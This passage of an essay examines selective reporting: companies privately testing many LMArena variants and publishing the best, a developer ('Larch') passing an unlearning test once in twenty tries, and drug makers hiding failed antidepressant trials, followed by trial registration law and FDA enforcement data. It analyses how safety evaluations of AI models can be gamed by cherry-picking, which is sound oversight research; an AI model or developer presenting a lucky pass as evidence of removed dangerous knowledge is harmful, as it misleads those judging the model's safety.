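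Singh and colleagues also ran two live experiments. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They call these the "extreme ends" of the scores, so a typical gap may be smaller.

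LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, roughly 27 points either way for one and 20 for the other. If those are 95 per cent margins, chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 points. But Singh and colleagues' point was that a company could benefit from chance by publishing only the copy that scored 1069, gaining four places without improving its model. Margins that wide also suggest that the copies had collected far fewer than 3,000 votes. With a margin of 27 points, the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is too low for a model that recently joined the leaderboard.

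### Learning from the test

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that runs a variant on its own servers receives every prompt visitors send to that variant. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. These prompts help to predict later ones, because 7.3 per cent of December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025.

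To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They scored them on ArenaHard, in which an AI model judges answers to a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data beat Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 23.5 per cent of the time, while the version with 70 per cent Arena data in its training mix won 49.9 per cent of the time. The added Arena data did not improve accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

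LMArena objected that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. That is a fair criticism of the measured gain, but some gain is still likely, because people who can see many of a test's questions can usually train a model to do better on it. New votes cancel out luck, but they don't remove this advantage, since a model fitted to the habits of Arena's visitors will also please later visitors.

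### The rules and how they changed

Singh and colleagues called the private testing undisclosed and believed that only some companies knew they could test several variants. They saw no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. The Decoder reports that LMArena also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the variant that people like best.

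LMArena was right that its published policy allowed private testing. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a later edit of the 2024 rules, includes the promised statement.

The operators also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena's rules of 8 September 2025 apply a "preliminary" label to any model that was tested anonymously, however many variants there were, until it has "enough" new votes, with no number given. If the site combines old and new votes, 2,000 new votes would reduce a lucky 11-point gain based on 3,000 votes to about 6.6 points, so part of the gain would remain when the label was removed.

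The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* contains two further rules. First, a company that wants a score for a model before its official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs. This rule addresses the problem that arose with Maverick. Second, once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

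Neither rule covers private tests. Arena's policy in force in late 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they choose. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and does not require that number to be disclosed. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, for disclosure of the number, and for the permanent publication of every tested variant's score.

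Arena's finances may make stricter rules harder to adopt. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. An operator that sells evaluations has a reason not to annoy the companies that use them, although nothing in the report suggests that money has influenced the rules.

### From a ranking to a removal claim

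A developer that makes twenty unlearning attempts and publishes one is much like a company that tests 27 variants and publishes one. In both cases, readers see an accurate score but not the number of tries. The developer can also learn about the test from private tries. Arena's remedy of collecting new votes after release corresponds to running a held-out test on the chosen model.

The Arena operators' defence that every company has the same access to private testing, one of their best, is weaker for removal claims, because Arena produces a ranking and a removal claim is a pass or a fail. If every company published the best of ten similar variants, their scores would all rise by roughly the same amount and the order would change little. But if every developer made twenty unlearning attempts and published the best, a pass would become weaker evidence for all of them, and equal access would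 not make a model that still held dangerous knowledge any safer.

The defence that private testing helps companies find their best model is also weaker for unlearning. Arena is meant to measure visitors' preferences, so a variant that keeps winning votes is better by that standard. A developer who picks the variant that scores lowest on questions about pathogens may choose the one that suppresses the knowledge most thoroughly, even if another variant has lost more of it.

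Outsiders would also find it much harder to count unlearning attempts. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because each one had to answer users on a public website to get votes. A developer can run and test every unlearning attempt on its own computers, so no script could have found Larch's nineteen failures.

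## Antidepressant trials: unpublished failures and the start of compulsory registration

Outsiders once knew as little about drug trials as they now know about unlearning attempts. A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the one that succeeded, and doctors who read the journals could not tell how many had been run. Researchers had argued for a public register of trials since the 1980s, but registration became routine only after 2004, when a lawsuit over an antidepressant drew attention to unpublished trials and a group of leading journals changed its rules to require it.

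### The argument for a register

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which the journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance. Larch's report on its one lucky pass in twenty attempts is a small-scale example.

Simes (1986), in *Publication bias*, compared published trials of ovarian cancer treatment with all the trials on a register, published or not. The published trials suggested that a more toxic chemotherapy substantially lengthened patients' lives. When all the registered trials were included, the benefit was small and quite possibly non-existent, according to a statistician who once worked for Simes, writing on the blog StatsChat (2013). The comparison depended on having such a register, and Simes proposed an international one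 covering all clinical trials.

Most of medicine had no such list. *The existence of publication bias and risk factors for its occurrence*, a review of the early evidence, called it "difficult, even impossible" to learn of every study in a field. In *Underreporting research is scientific misconduct*, Chalmers also wanted researchers to register trials at their inception. Another paper, *Publication bias*, combined four investigations that had followed a total of 997 studies from their start. The odds of publication were almost three times as high for studies with significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce. In every case, investigators rather than journal editors were the reason a study went unpublished.

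In 1997, the US Congress passed a law that required a public register of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. Its main purpose was to help patients find trials they could join. The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies and researchers used it at first.

### Paroxetine in children and adolescents

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it only for adults. Doctors could still prescribe it to younger patients, but GSK could not lawfully market it for them. According to a lawsuit described in Psychiatric News' *Drug Maker Charged With Fraud Over Paxil Marketing* (2004), doctors wrote nearly 900,000 Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002.

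A doctor looking for evidence would have found Study 329, in which 275 adolescents with major depression took paroxetine, a placebo (a dummy pill) or an older antidepressant for eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* The psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors published the trial in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

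The US government later alleged that this article was misleading, because the trial had failed to show that the drug worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* also alleges that GSK did not make available the data from two other trials in which paroxetine failed to show a benefit for depressed patients under 18. Healy, a psychiatrist and prominent critic of the company, says that company staff wrote in an internal document that neither Study 329 nor another trial, Study 377, showed the drug working in minors, and proposed publishing the good parts of Study 329.

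New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud on 2 June 2004. In *GlaxoSmithKline faces US lawsuit over concealment of trial results*, Dyer (2004) reported that no US public authority had brought such a case before. Spitzer alleged that GSK had tested paroxetine's efficacy in five trials on children and adolescents and published data from only one, while telling its sales staff of the drug's "REMARKABLE efficacy and safety" in depressed adolescents. He also cited a 1998 company document about managing the release of data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". GSK replied that the document did not reflect the company's position (PBS, 2004).

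GSK denied the charges. It said it had given every paediatric study to the FDA and other regulators worldwide, and had publicly communicated data from all the studies. If the first claim is true, regulators had a complete record of the trials while doctors depended on whatever the company chose to publish or present.

GSK settled the case in August 2004 without a trial. It paid New York $2.5 million and agreed to post the results of all its drug trials conducted after 27 December 2000 on its website by December 2005. GSK called the charges "unfounded" and said it was settling to avoid the cost of a long case, according to Psychiatric News' *GSK to Post All Study Results On Web Site* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies* described GSK as the first major drug maker to agree to disclose all its studies. Posting results would reveal unpublished failures, but would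 not show whether a trial's primary outcome had been changed.

In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to several federal charges, including that Paxil's labelling was false and misleading about use in patients under 18. The $3 billion it agreed to pay also covered other drugs and other conduct. The Justice Department presented its account of the misleading article and the two missing trials as allegations.

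Study 329 is still in the literature. Researchers who reanalysed the trial in 2015 found paroxetine "ineffective and unsafe" for adolescents, but the journal attached its first warning, an expression of concern, only on 30 September 2025. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a suit to force a retraction because the lawyer who brought it lacked standing, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), which also reported that the journal had not finished its own review. The lawyer has since sued again for a corrective notice, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*.

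### The journal editors' rule

In September 2004, a few weeks after the settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it. For any trial that began after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register before the first participant enrolled, and the entry had to name the primary outcome. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. The register had to be open to the public and have some way of validating its data. Only ClinicalTrials.gov met these requirements at the time, according to HCPLive.

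The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but companies wanted articles in these journals because doctors read them. A company can't know at the start which of its trials will succeed, so to be able to publish any success in a leading journal, it has to register every trial that might produce one. The failures then appear on the register too. This works only if companies have to register trials before the results are known, because otherwise they would register only the successes.

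The rule gave companies no reason to register trials they never meant to publish in these journals, and it did not require anyone to report results. A company could still leave the results of a registered trial unpublished, although outsiders would now know that the trial existed.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, cite a 73 per cent increase in registrations within five months in 2005. Some of that increase probably came from older trials, which researchers had to register by September. Many journals that endorse the registration rule have continued to publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. In 2007 Congress made registration a legal duty for many trials and also required researchers to report results.

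### The FDA's files and the journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how much unpublished trials had distorted the evidence for 12 antidepressants. The FDA approved these drugs between 1987 and 2004, so nearly all the trials predate the editors' rule.

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The protocol, or detailed plan, must set out in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company later submits the results obtained by those methods, together with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. Turner's team got paper copies of the reviews for the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. The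 reviews for the other four drugs were on the FDA's website.

The reviews covered 74 trials with a total of 12,564 patients. Each trial compared a drug with a placebo in the short-term treatment of depression. Turner and colleagues looked for a journal article on each trial, matching them by details such as the drug, the doses and the number of patients. If they found nothing, they asked the company, eventually sending a certified letter with a deadline.

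They sorted the trials by the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome. "Questionable" trials were neither positive nor clearly negative. Some had no significant result on the primary outcome but several on secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
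| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94 per cent) as positive, but the success rate in the FDA's analysis was 51 per cent.

Both of Larch's main tricks contributed to this gap. If the companies had left the same 23 trials unpublished but reported the other 51 accurately, 37 of those 51 (73 per cent) would have been positive. Leaving out whole trials therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51 to 73 per cent, and misleading articles raised it from 73 to 94. In each of the 11 misleading articles, the result for the planned primary outcome was not significant and the authors put a more favourable result in its place. Nine left out the planned result altogether. Whether an article "conveyed" a positive result was partly a matter of judgement. Few articles named a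 primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues treated the first drug–placebo comparison in the results as the main one.

They also measured how large the drugs' effects appeared to be. Their measure, Hedges's $g$, is the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The reviews and articles often left out the averages, so they worked back from the reported P value to the $t$ statistic and then used

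$$g = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{drug}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{placebo}}}}$$

where the two $n$ terms are the numbers of patients in each group. (They also made a small correction for sample size.) By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

In the FDA's data, the average effect size was 0.37 for trials that were published in a journal and 0.15 for those that weren't. The average for all trials was 0.31 in the FDA's data but 0.41 in the journal articles, 32 per cent higher. The inflation varied by drug, from 11 per cent for a slow-release form of paroxetine to 69 per cent for nefazodone. Fluoxetine (Prozac) looked 14 per cent more effective in the journals even though all its trials were published, so a register that listed only the existence of trials would not have exposed the inflation.

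When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, each of the 12 drugs beat the placebo, so these results don't mean that the drugs are useless. The formula helps to explain why so many trials failed anyway. In a trial with 75 patients in each group, close to the typical size here, the difference is significant only if the measured $g$ is at least about 0.32. A drug with a true effect of 0.31 would reach that slightly less than half the time. About half of the trials should therefore have failed, which makes a literature in which 94 per cent succeed hard to believe.

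Turner and colleagues could not tell why trials went unpublished. They did not count articles that covered several trials at once, so a few of the 23 trials they classed as unpublished had appeared in print. The unpublished trials were about as large as the others, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

### Why the comparison needed an outside record

The published articles alone gave little sign that anything was missing. A funnel plot, a common check for unpublished studies, plots each study's effect against its size. It tends to be lopsided if small studies with poor results have gone unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this check to the journal data that Turner and colleagues had collected and reports no such pattern for any of the 12 drugs, even though more than a quarter of the patients were missing from those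 data. Turner and colleagues write that no statistical test is known to detect or rule out such bias reliably.

The FDA's files made the measurement possible because they held each trial's plan and result, and because companies had to submit both before knowing whether the FDA would approve the drug. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* mentions reviewers who similarly obtained the data from six unpublished trials through the British drug regulator.

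The record is limited to trials that companies ran to win approval, and the FDA approved all 12 of the drugs. It was also of little use to ordinary doctors, who were unlikely to make freedom-of-information requests for it before prescribing. But the record did exist, whereas nobody outside Larch has a record of Larch's attempts.

### Newer antidepressants

In their 2022 study, Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 trials, involving 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive.

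The improvement was in the reporting of trials that were not positive. Seven of these 15 trials (47 per cent) appeared in journals with accurate conclusions, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. (The 2022 study counts 4 accurate reports out of 37 for the older drugs, while the 2008 study has 3 out of 36.) Six went unpublished. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined article that used a different method of handling dropouts and reported a positive result.

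The average effect was now 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. This gap of 0.05 is half the earlier one, but the relative inflation fell less, from 32 to about 21 per cent. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared. This analysis probably understates the inflation in the journals, because the FDA tends to approve the doses that did well in trials.

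The average also hides large differences between drugs. For the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every trial, including five failures, appeared in a journal with an accurate conclusion. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative. Only the positive ones appeared in journals, so a doctor reading them would have seen no failures.

Turner and colleagues think that the registration rules played a major part in the improvement, and several other before-and-after studies suggest the same. They add that antidepressants attracted so many lawsuits and critical articles that companies might have become more open without any new rules. With only four drugs, one company's habits can also change the totals substantially.

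Turner and colleagues' list of trials gives a public register number for eight of the 15 trials that were not positive. Journals reported six of those eight accurately, and the other two appeared in the combined article. Of the seven trials without a number, one was reported accurately and six were never published. Turner and colleagues don't discuss this difference. Registration may have made failures harder to leave unpublished, but the trials without numbers were probably also older, and attitudes were changing anyway. Someone searching only the public registers would probably have missed all six unpublished trials, which Turner and colleagues found because the companies had reported them to the FDA.

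## The FDA Amendments Act: what must be registered, reported and penalised

Doctors could request the FDA's files on failed antidepressant trials, but few did. In 2007 Congress gave the public more direct access to trial results. Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act requires companies, universities and other organisations to register many of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and to post the results there, whether or not a journal publishes them. The Act sets deadlines and allows fines, so it is a useful test of how developers might behave if a law required them to register unlearning attempts.

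People disagreed for ten years about which trials the Act covered. The Department of Health and Human Services settled the question with a regulation known as the Final Rule, which appeared in September 2016 and took effect in January 2017. The first results under it were due in January 2018.

### Which trials the law covers

The Act applies to any "applicable clinical trial". *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, sets out the conditions. A drug trial must test a drug or biological product that the FDA regulates, be past phase 1, and compare the treatment with something. The last condition excludes little, because a comparison with the patients' own condition before treatment is enough. The trial also needs a link to the United States, such as a site there or a product made there and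 exported for the study. The rules for medical devices are similar, but they exempt prototype tests and small feasibility studies.

Phase 1 trials are usually the first tests of a drug in people and mainly assess its safety and dose. The Act exempts them, so a company that abandons a drug after phase 1 does not have to tell the public that it tested the drug.

Most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the Act. The register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). (Califf had recently led the FDA.) The paper cites a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15 per cent of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to meet the Act's criteria. Researchers register the rest for other reasons, including the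 journal editors' rule.

### What the sponsor must file

The duties fall on a "responsible party", normally the sponsor (the organisation that starts and controls the trial). The sponsor can pass the role to the lead researcher.

The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days after the first participant enrols. The law is looser than the ethical standard. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* notes that since 2008 the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, has called for registration before a trial starts. The three weeks probably do little harm in a drug trial, since hardly any participants will have finished treatment, but an unlearning attempt can be over much sooner. Scholten and colleagues needed 20 minutes per run for a small language model. At that rate, a developer with one processor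 could finish about 1,500 runs in 21 days and then decide which to register.

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, when the last participant is examined or treated for the primary outcome. The deadline applies even if the sponsor stopped the trial early. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) lists what the results must contain: how many participants went through each stage, who they were, the primary and secondary outcomes, any appropriate statistical tests, and the harms participants suffered.

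The sponsor must also upload the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, but only together with the results. *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* (DeVito and Goldacre, 2021) found that 99.1 per cent of trials with posted results had met this duty (a sponsor can meet it in part by declaring that it had no analysis plan). Of the 3,414 trials in the study whose results were due but not posted, only 107 had either document on the register. A sponsor that withholds its results therefore usually withholds its plan too, and the public can see only the shorter registration entry.

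Sponsors can legally delay reporting. They can certify that the product is still unapproved or that they are seeking approval for a new use. The results are then due 30 days after FDA approval or certain other events that end the application, and no later than two years after the certificate. Since the sponsor must file the certificate within the first year, results can lawfully stay off the register for nearly three years after the trial ends. A sponsor can also ask for more time for "good cause", which neither the Act nor the Final Rule defines. King & Spalding report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the register, accepts reasons such as natural disasters and the need to protect ongoing data collection. In extraordinary circumstances, the sponsor can request a waiver.

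Sponsors must make all these requests before the results are due. DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors had asked too late in 34 per cent of the 1,354 trials with certificates of delay.

The Act also connects the register to drug approval. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement stated in January 2023 that anyone submitting certain applications to the agency must certify that every covered trial mentioned in them has met the requirements. This gives a company that hopes to sell a drug a strong reason to comply. It gives no such reason to a company that abandons a drug and so never applies, even though that company's trials are the most likely to have failed.

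### How many trials report

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, did the first full check of compliance with the Final Rule. They downloaded the entire register in September 2019 and wrote software that applied the Rule's criteria to each of its 316,342 trials. They excluded trials if the public data left it unclear whether results were due, and also excluded 666 trials with a certificate of delay.

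That left 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 per cent) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8 per cent). The other 1,523 had no results. Some sponsors were only slightly late, as half of all due trials had results within 424 days of completion, 59 days past the deadline.

DeVito and Goldacre repeated the count sixteen months later. In April 2026 the FDA published its own analysis and found that no results had been submitted for 29.6 per cent of trials that were past their deadline and "highly likely" to be covered (FDA, 2026). The agency did not say how many trials had reported on time.

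| Date of count | Trials due | Results on time | Results at any time | No results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FDA, published April 2026 | not stated | not stated | 70.4% | 29.6% |

Some of the slow progress that the last column seems to show up to 2021 would have happened anyway, because sponsors had more time to catch up. In September 2019 no trial under the Final Rule could have been overdue for more than about 20 months, but by January 2021 some had been overdue for three years. The share reporting on time isn't affected by this extra time, and it did not improve. Subtracting the 2019 counts from the 2021 counts suggests that about 4,650 trials came due in between and that roughly 38 per cent of them reported on time. The pandemic may have delayed some of them.

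The FDA's figure is hard to compare with the other two. King & Spalding note that the agency did not disclose the period it examined, and assume that the trials without results are the more than 3,000 that the FDA sent reminders about. If that is right, the FDA looked at only about 10,000 trials. DeVito and Goldacre had already found nearly 9,000 due by January 2021, and thousands more must have come due since, so the agency was probably using a narrower definition.

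DeVito and colleagues cite two older studies that found much lower rates. In one from 2012, 22 per cent of trials had reported, and in one from 2015, 13.4 per cent had reported within a year. Both included trials that the law did not cover, because nobody could reliably identify the covered ones before the Final Rule. Comparing later rates with these figures therefore makes the improvement look larger than it was.

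*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that in February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to report to trials from 2007 to 2017, and that the tracker built by DeVito's team does not reflect the ruling. All the counts leave out these trials, so they understate the full backlog.

Sponsors do better at registering trials than at reporting them. DeVito and Goldacre found that 88.4 per cent of 27,645 covered trials were registered within the 21 days. The rest were late by a median of 111 days, long enough in some trials for the first participants to have finished treatment. The 88.4 per cent is an upper bound, because trials that were never registered are missing from the data.

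### Which sponsors report

Companies report on time more often than universities and hospitals, although GSK and its competitors were the reason for much of the public anger. In the 2019 data, after adjustment for factors such as trial phase and sponsor experience, the odds that a company had reported on time were about three times those for sponsors that were neither companies nor part of the US government. The US government had the lowest rate of the three groups that year, at 31.4 per cent, although it had only 194 due trials. In the 2021 data, companies had reported 45.2 per cent of their due trials on time, and all other sponsors together about 35 per cent.

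Experience matters even more. DeVito and Goldacre divided the trials by how many the sponsor had on the register:

| Trials the sponsor had registered | Registered within 21 days | Results within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | 86.1% | 19.4% |
| 12–220 | 85.8% | 29.7% |
| 221–987 | 88.5% | 47.2% |
| 988–3,341 | 93.1% | 66.5% |

The second column hardly changes, while the third more than triples. Almost anyone can fill in a registration form at the start, when the team is together and needs an entry to publish in a good journal. The results come due years later, when the researchers may have moved on and a small sponsor may have nobody assigned to submit them. Califf and colleagues cite interviews in which trial staff said that confusion about the requirements was a main obstacle and that a central office experienced with the register helped greatly.

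Califf and colleagues also write that companies are clearly improving year after year, but the study they cite, by DeVito and Goldacre, doesn't support this. Its tables give no yearly figures for companies, and across all sponsors, trials that began after the Final Rule took effect were reported on time slightly less often than older ones (37 against 41 per cent).

DeVito and colleagues plotted how long each group of sponsors took to report results. Companies submitted a burst of results as the deadline approached, which suggests that many had planned for it. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Some of those companies may have closed, and others may have had a result they preferred not to post.

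### Notices, reminders and fines

The FDA first sends the sponsor a preliminary notice, or pre-notice, that describes the possible violation and asks for a correction within 30 days. It then reviews the record again, and if it concludes that the sponsor broke the law, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. It publishes the formal notice and, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Open Up Your Eyes*, sends it to NIH. A sponsor that hasn't taken adequate action within 30 days of the formal notice risks a fine.

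Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, gives the maximum fine as 10,000 dollars a day until the sponsor corrects the violation. A year's delay would cost about 3.65 million dollars, a serious sum for a small company or a university department. NIH can also withhold grants from those who have failed to report earlier studies, as UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group) explains in a paper on the Act. In principle, the FDA can also go to court for an injunction or seek criminal prosecution.

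The FDA has made little use of these powers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. On 7 July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices still had eight entries and listed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex, which brings the total to at least ten.

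The FDA's lists show that formal notices follow pre-notices slowly. *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* gives the date of each pre-notice up to October 2024, which can be compared with the date of the formal notice for seven of the eight sponsors on the July list. The shortest gap was about nine months, and the gap for Mezzion, a drug company, was more than two years.

The pre-notice list also has no entries between March 2016 and late February 2020, so the FDA apparently warned nobody during the first two years in which results fell due under the Final Rule. It sent about 30 pre-notices in the rest of 2020, when well over a thousand trials were overdue.

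Roughly three-quarters of the pre-notices on that list went to companies, many of them small, even though universities and hospitals report less reliably. The FDA may have had good reasons for this. Califf and colleagues write that the agency sets priorities according to the possible effect on public health and the risk to participants, and that it must gather evidence that a trial is covered before it can act. Some of that evidence is confidential, so an outsider's list of violators will never match the FDA's exactly.

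The campaign group UAEM filed a formal petition for stronger FDA enforcement in February 2023 (on 27 February, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills). According to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion over when to enforce the law.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not cleared NIH's quality check. In one day it contacted nearly ten times as many sponsors as had received pre-notices in the previous 12 years. The reminders had no legal force of their own, and the FDA described them as an extra chance to comply before it considered formal steps.

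The warnings seem to work on the sponsors that get them. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that researchers led by Ramachandran obtained FDA records on 57 pre-notices about missing information and found that sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit it. Two of the formal notices also had quick effects. The first went to Acceleron in 2021 over a trial of a cancer drug that the company had dropped, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Acceleron had published the results behind a journal's paywall in 2019 but added them to the register only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen received a notice in 2022 over a late-stage trial in which its dry-eye drug had missed its primary endpoints, and it submitted the data within 30 days.

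Acceleron had published its result, so it can hardly have been hiding it. Ocugen's trial had failed, which gave it an obvious motive for delay, but that doesn't prove the delay was deliberate.

### Reminders in Europe

The European Union has a similar law and has also relied on reminders. Its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, requires sponsors to post a scientific summary and a lay summary of their results on a shared database, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). The first study of compliance, a preprint, found that fewer than half of the phase 2 to 4 trials with results due had fully complied on time, according to Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026).

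Health and patient groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) about this on 15 June 2026. In the letter, which the French group Formindep (2026) has posted, they asked for reminders to sponsors, public data on compliance and checks on the quality of what sponsors upload. The EMA replied on 2 July, in *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), that the database now emails its users about results, that national regulators can track reporting in their own countries, and that by the end of 2026 its public quarterly reports will include the number of trials with results.

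The letter does not mention fines, and the EMA is less able than the FDA to impose them because it runs the database, while the member states authorise and supervise the trials. Maximum fines vary by country. An older survey reported by RAPS found that most were between 25,000 and 50,000 euros, with Belgium's at 250,000. Citeline writes that no sponsor has yet been sanctioned for failing to report on CTIS.

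Reminders appear to have helped in Europe too. Mondaq's *Clinical Trials Regulation In Ireland And The EU* reports that reminders sent in 2025 led to a substantial increase in posted results. It gives no figures, and some of the results might have been posted anyway.

The European study also found that some sponsors had posted a document with no participant numbers or no data on the primary outcome, while others had blacked out the data or said they were still analysing it. A simple count of uploads would miss these problems. TranspariMED, a campaign group whose founder helped organise the letter, says in *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* that nobody in Europe seems to have been checking these files. In the United States, NIH reviews each submission and often sends it back more than once, at a cost of up to 14.5 million dollars a year. TranspariMED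 also wants the public to be able to see which sponsors have failed to report, as they can on ClinicalTrials.gov.

### Would fines close the gap?

DeVito and colleagues blame the low rates on weak enforcement. When they took their count in autumn 2019, the FDA had not issued a single formal notice. Events since then mostly fit their explanation. A sponsor that ignores the deadline is unlikely to get a pre-notice, and none has yet paid a fine.

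Marty Makary, who led the FDA when it sent the reminders, accused companies of suppressing bad results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold replied that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The lawyers Al-Faruque interviewed added that some researchers don't know the duty exists. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), also by lawyers, lists similar failures, such as poor tracking of when trials end. These lawyers advise sponsors, so one would expect them to prefer the innocent explanation.

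The data by type of sponsor still favour them. Nobody has paid a fine, so fear of fines can't easily explain why on-time reporting ranges from 19 per cent among the least experienced sponsors to 66 per cent among the most experienced. Universities and government agencies also don't look like the sponsors with most to hide, since they generally have less money at stake in a drug than its maker does. The speed of responses to pre-notices is further evidence, because a sponsor that can submit results in 22 days probably had them ready.

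None of this shows that fines would be useless. Large companies expect to bring many more drugs to the FDA, so they have more reason than small sponsors to stay on good terms with it. A pre-notice is both a reminder and a threat, and we can't tell from 57 prompt replies which of the two led sponsors to reply. The messages of March 2026 come closer to a plain reminder. It would be informative to count how many of those 3,000 trials have since reported results, especially in comparison with similar trials whose sponsors got no message.

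The two explanations can apply to different trials. Reminders and competent staff probably account for most of the difference between a sponsor that reports 20 per cent of its trials on time and one that reports 66 per cent. They will do little to change the behaviour of a company that knows the deadline but has decided to delay reporting a failed trial. The law's only means of making such a company report is a fine, which the FDA has not imposed.

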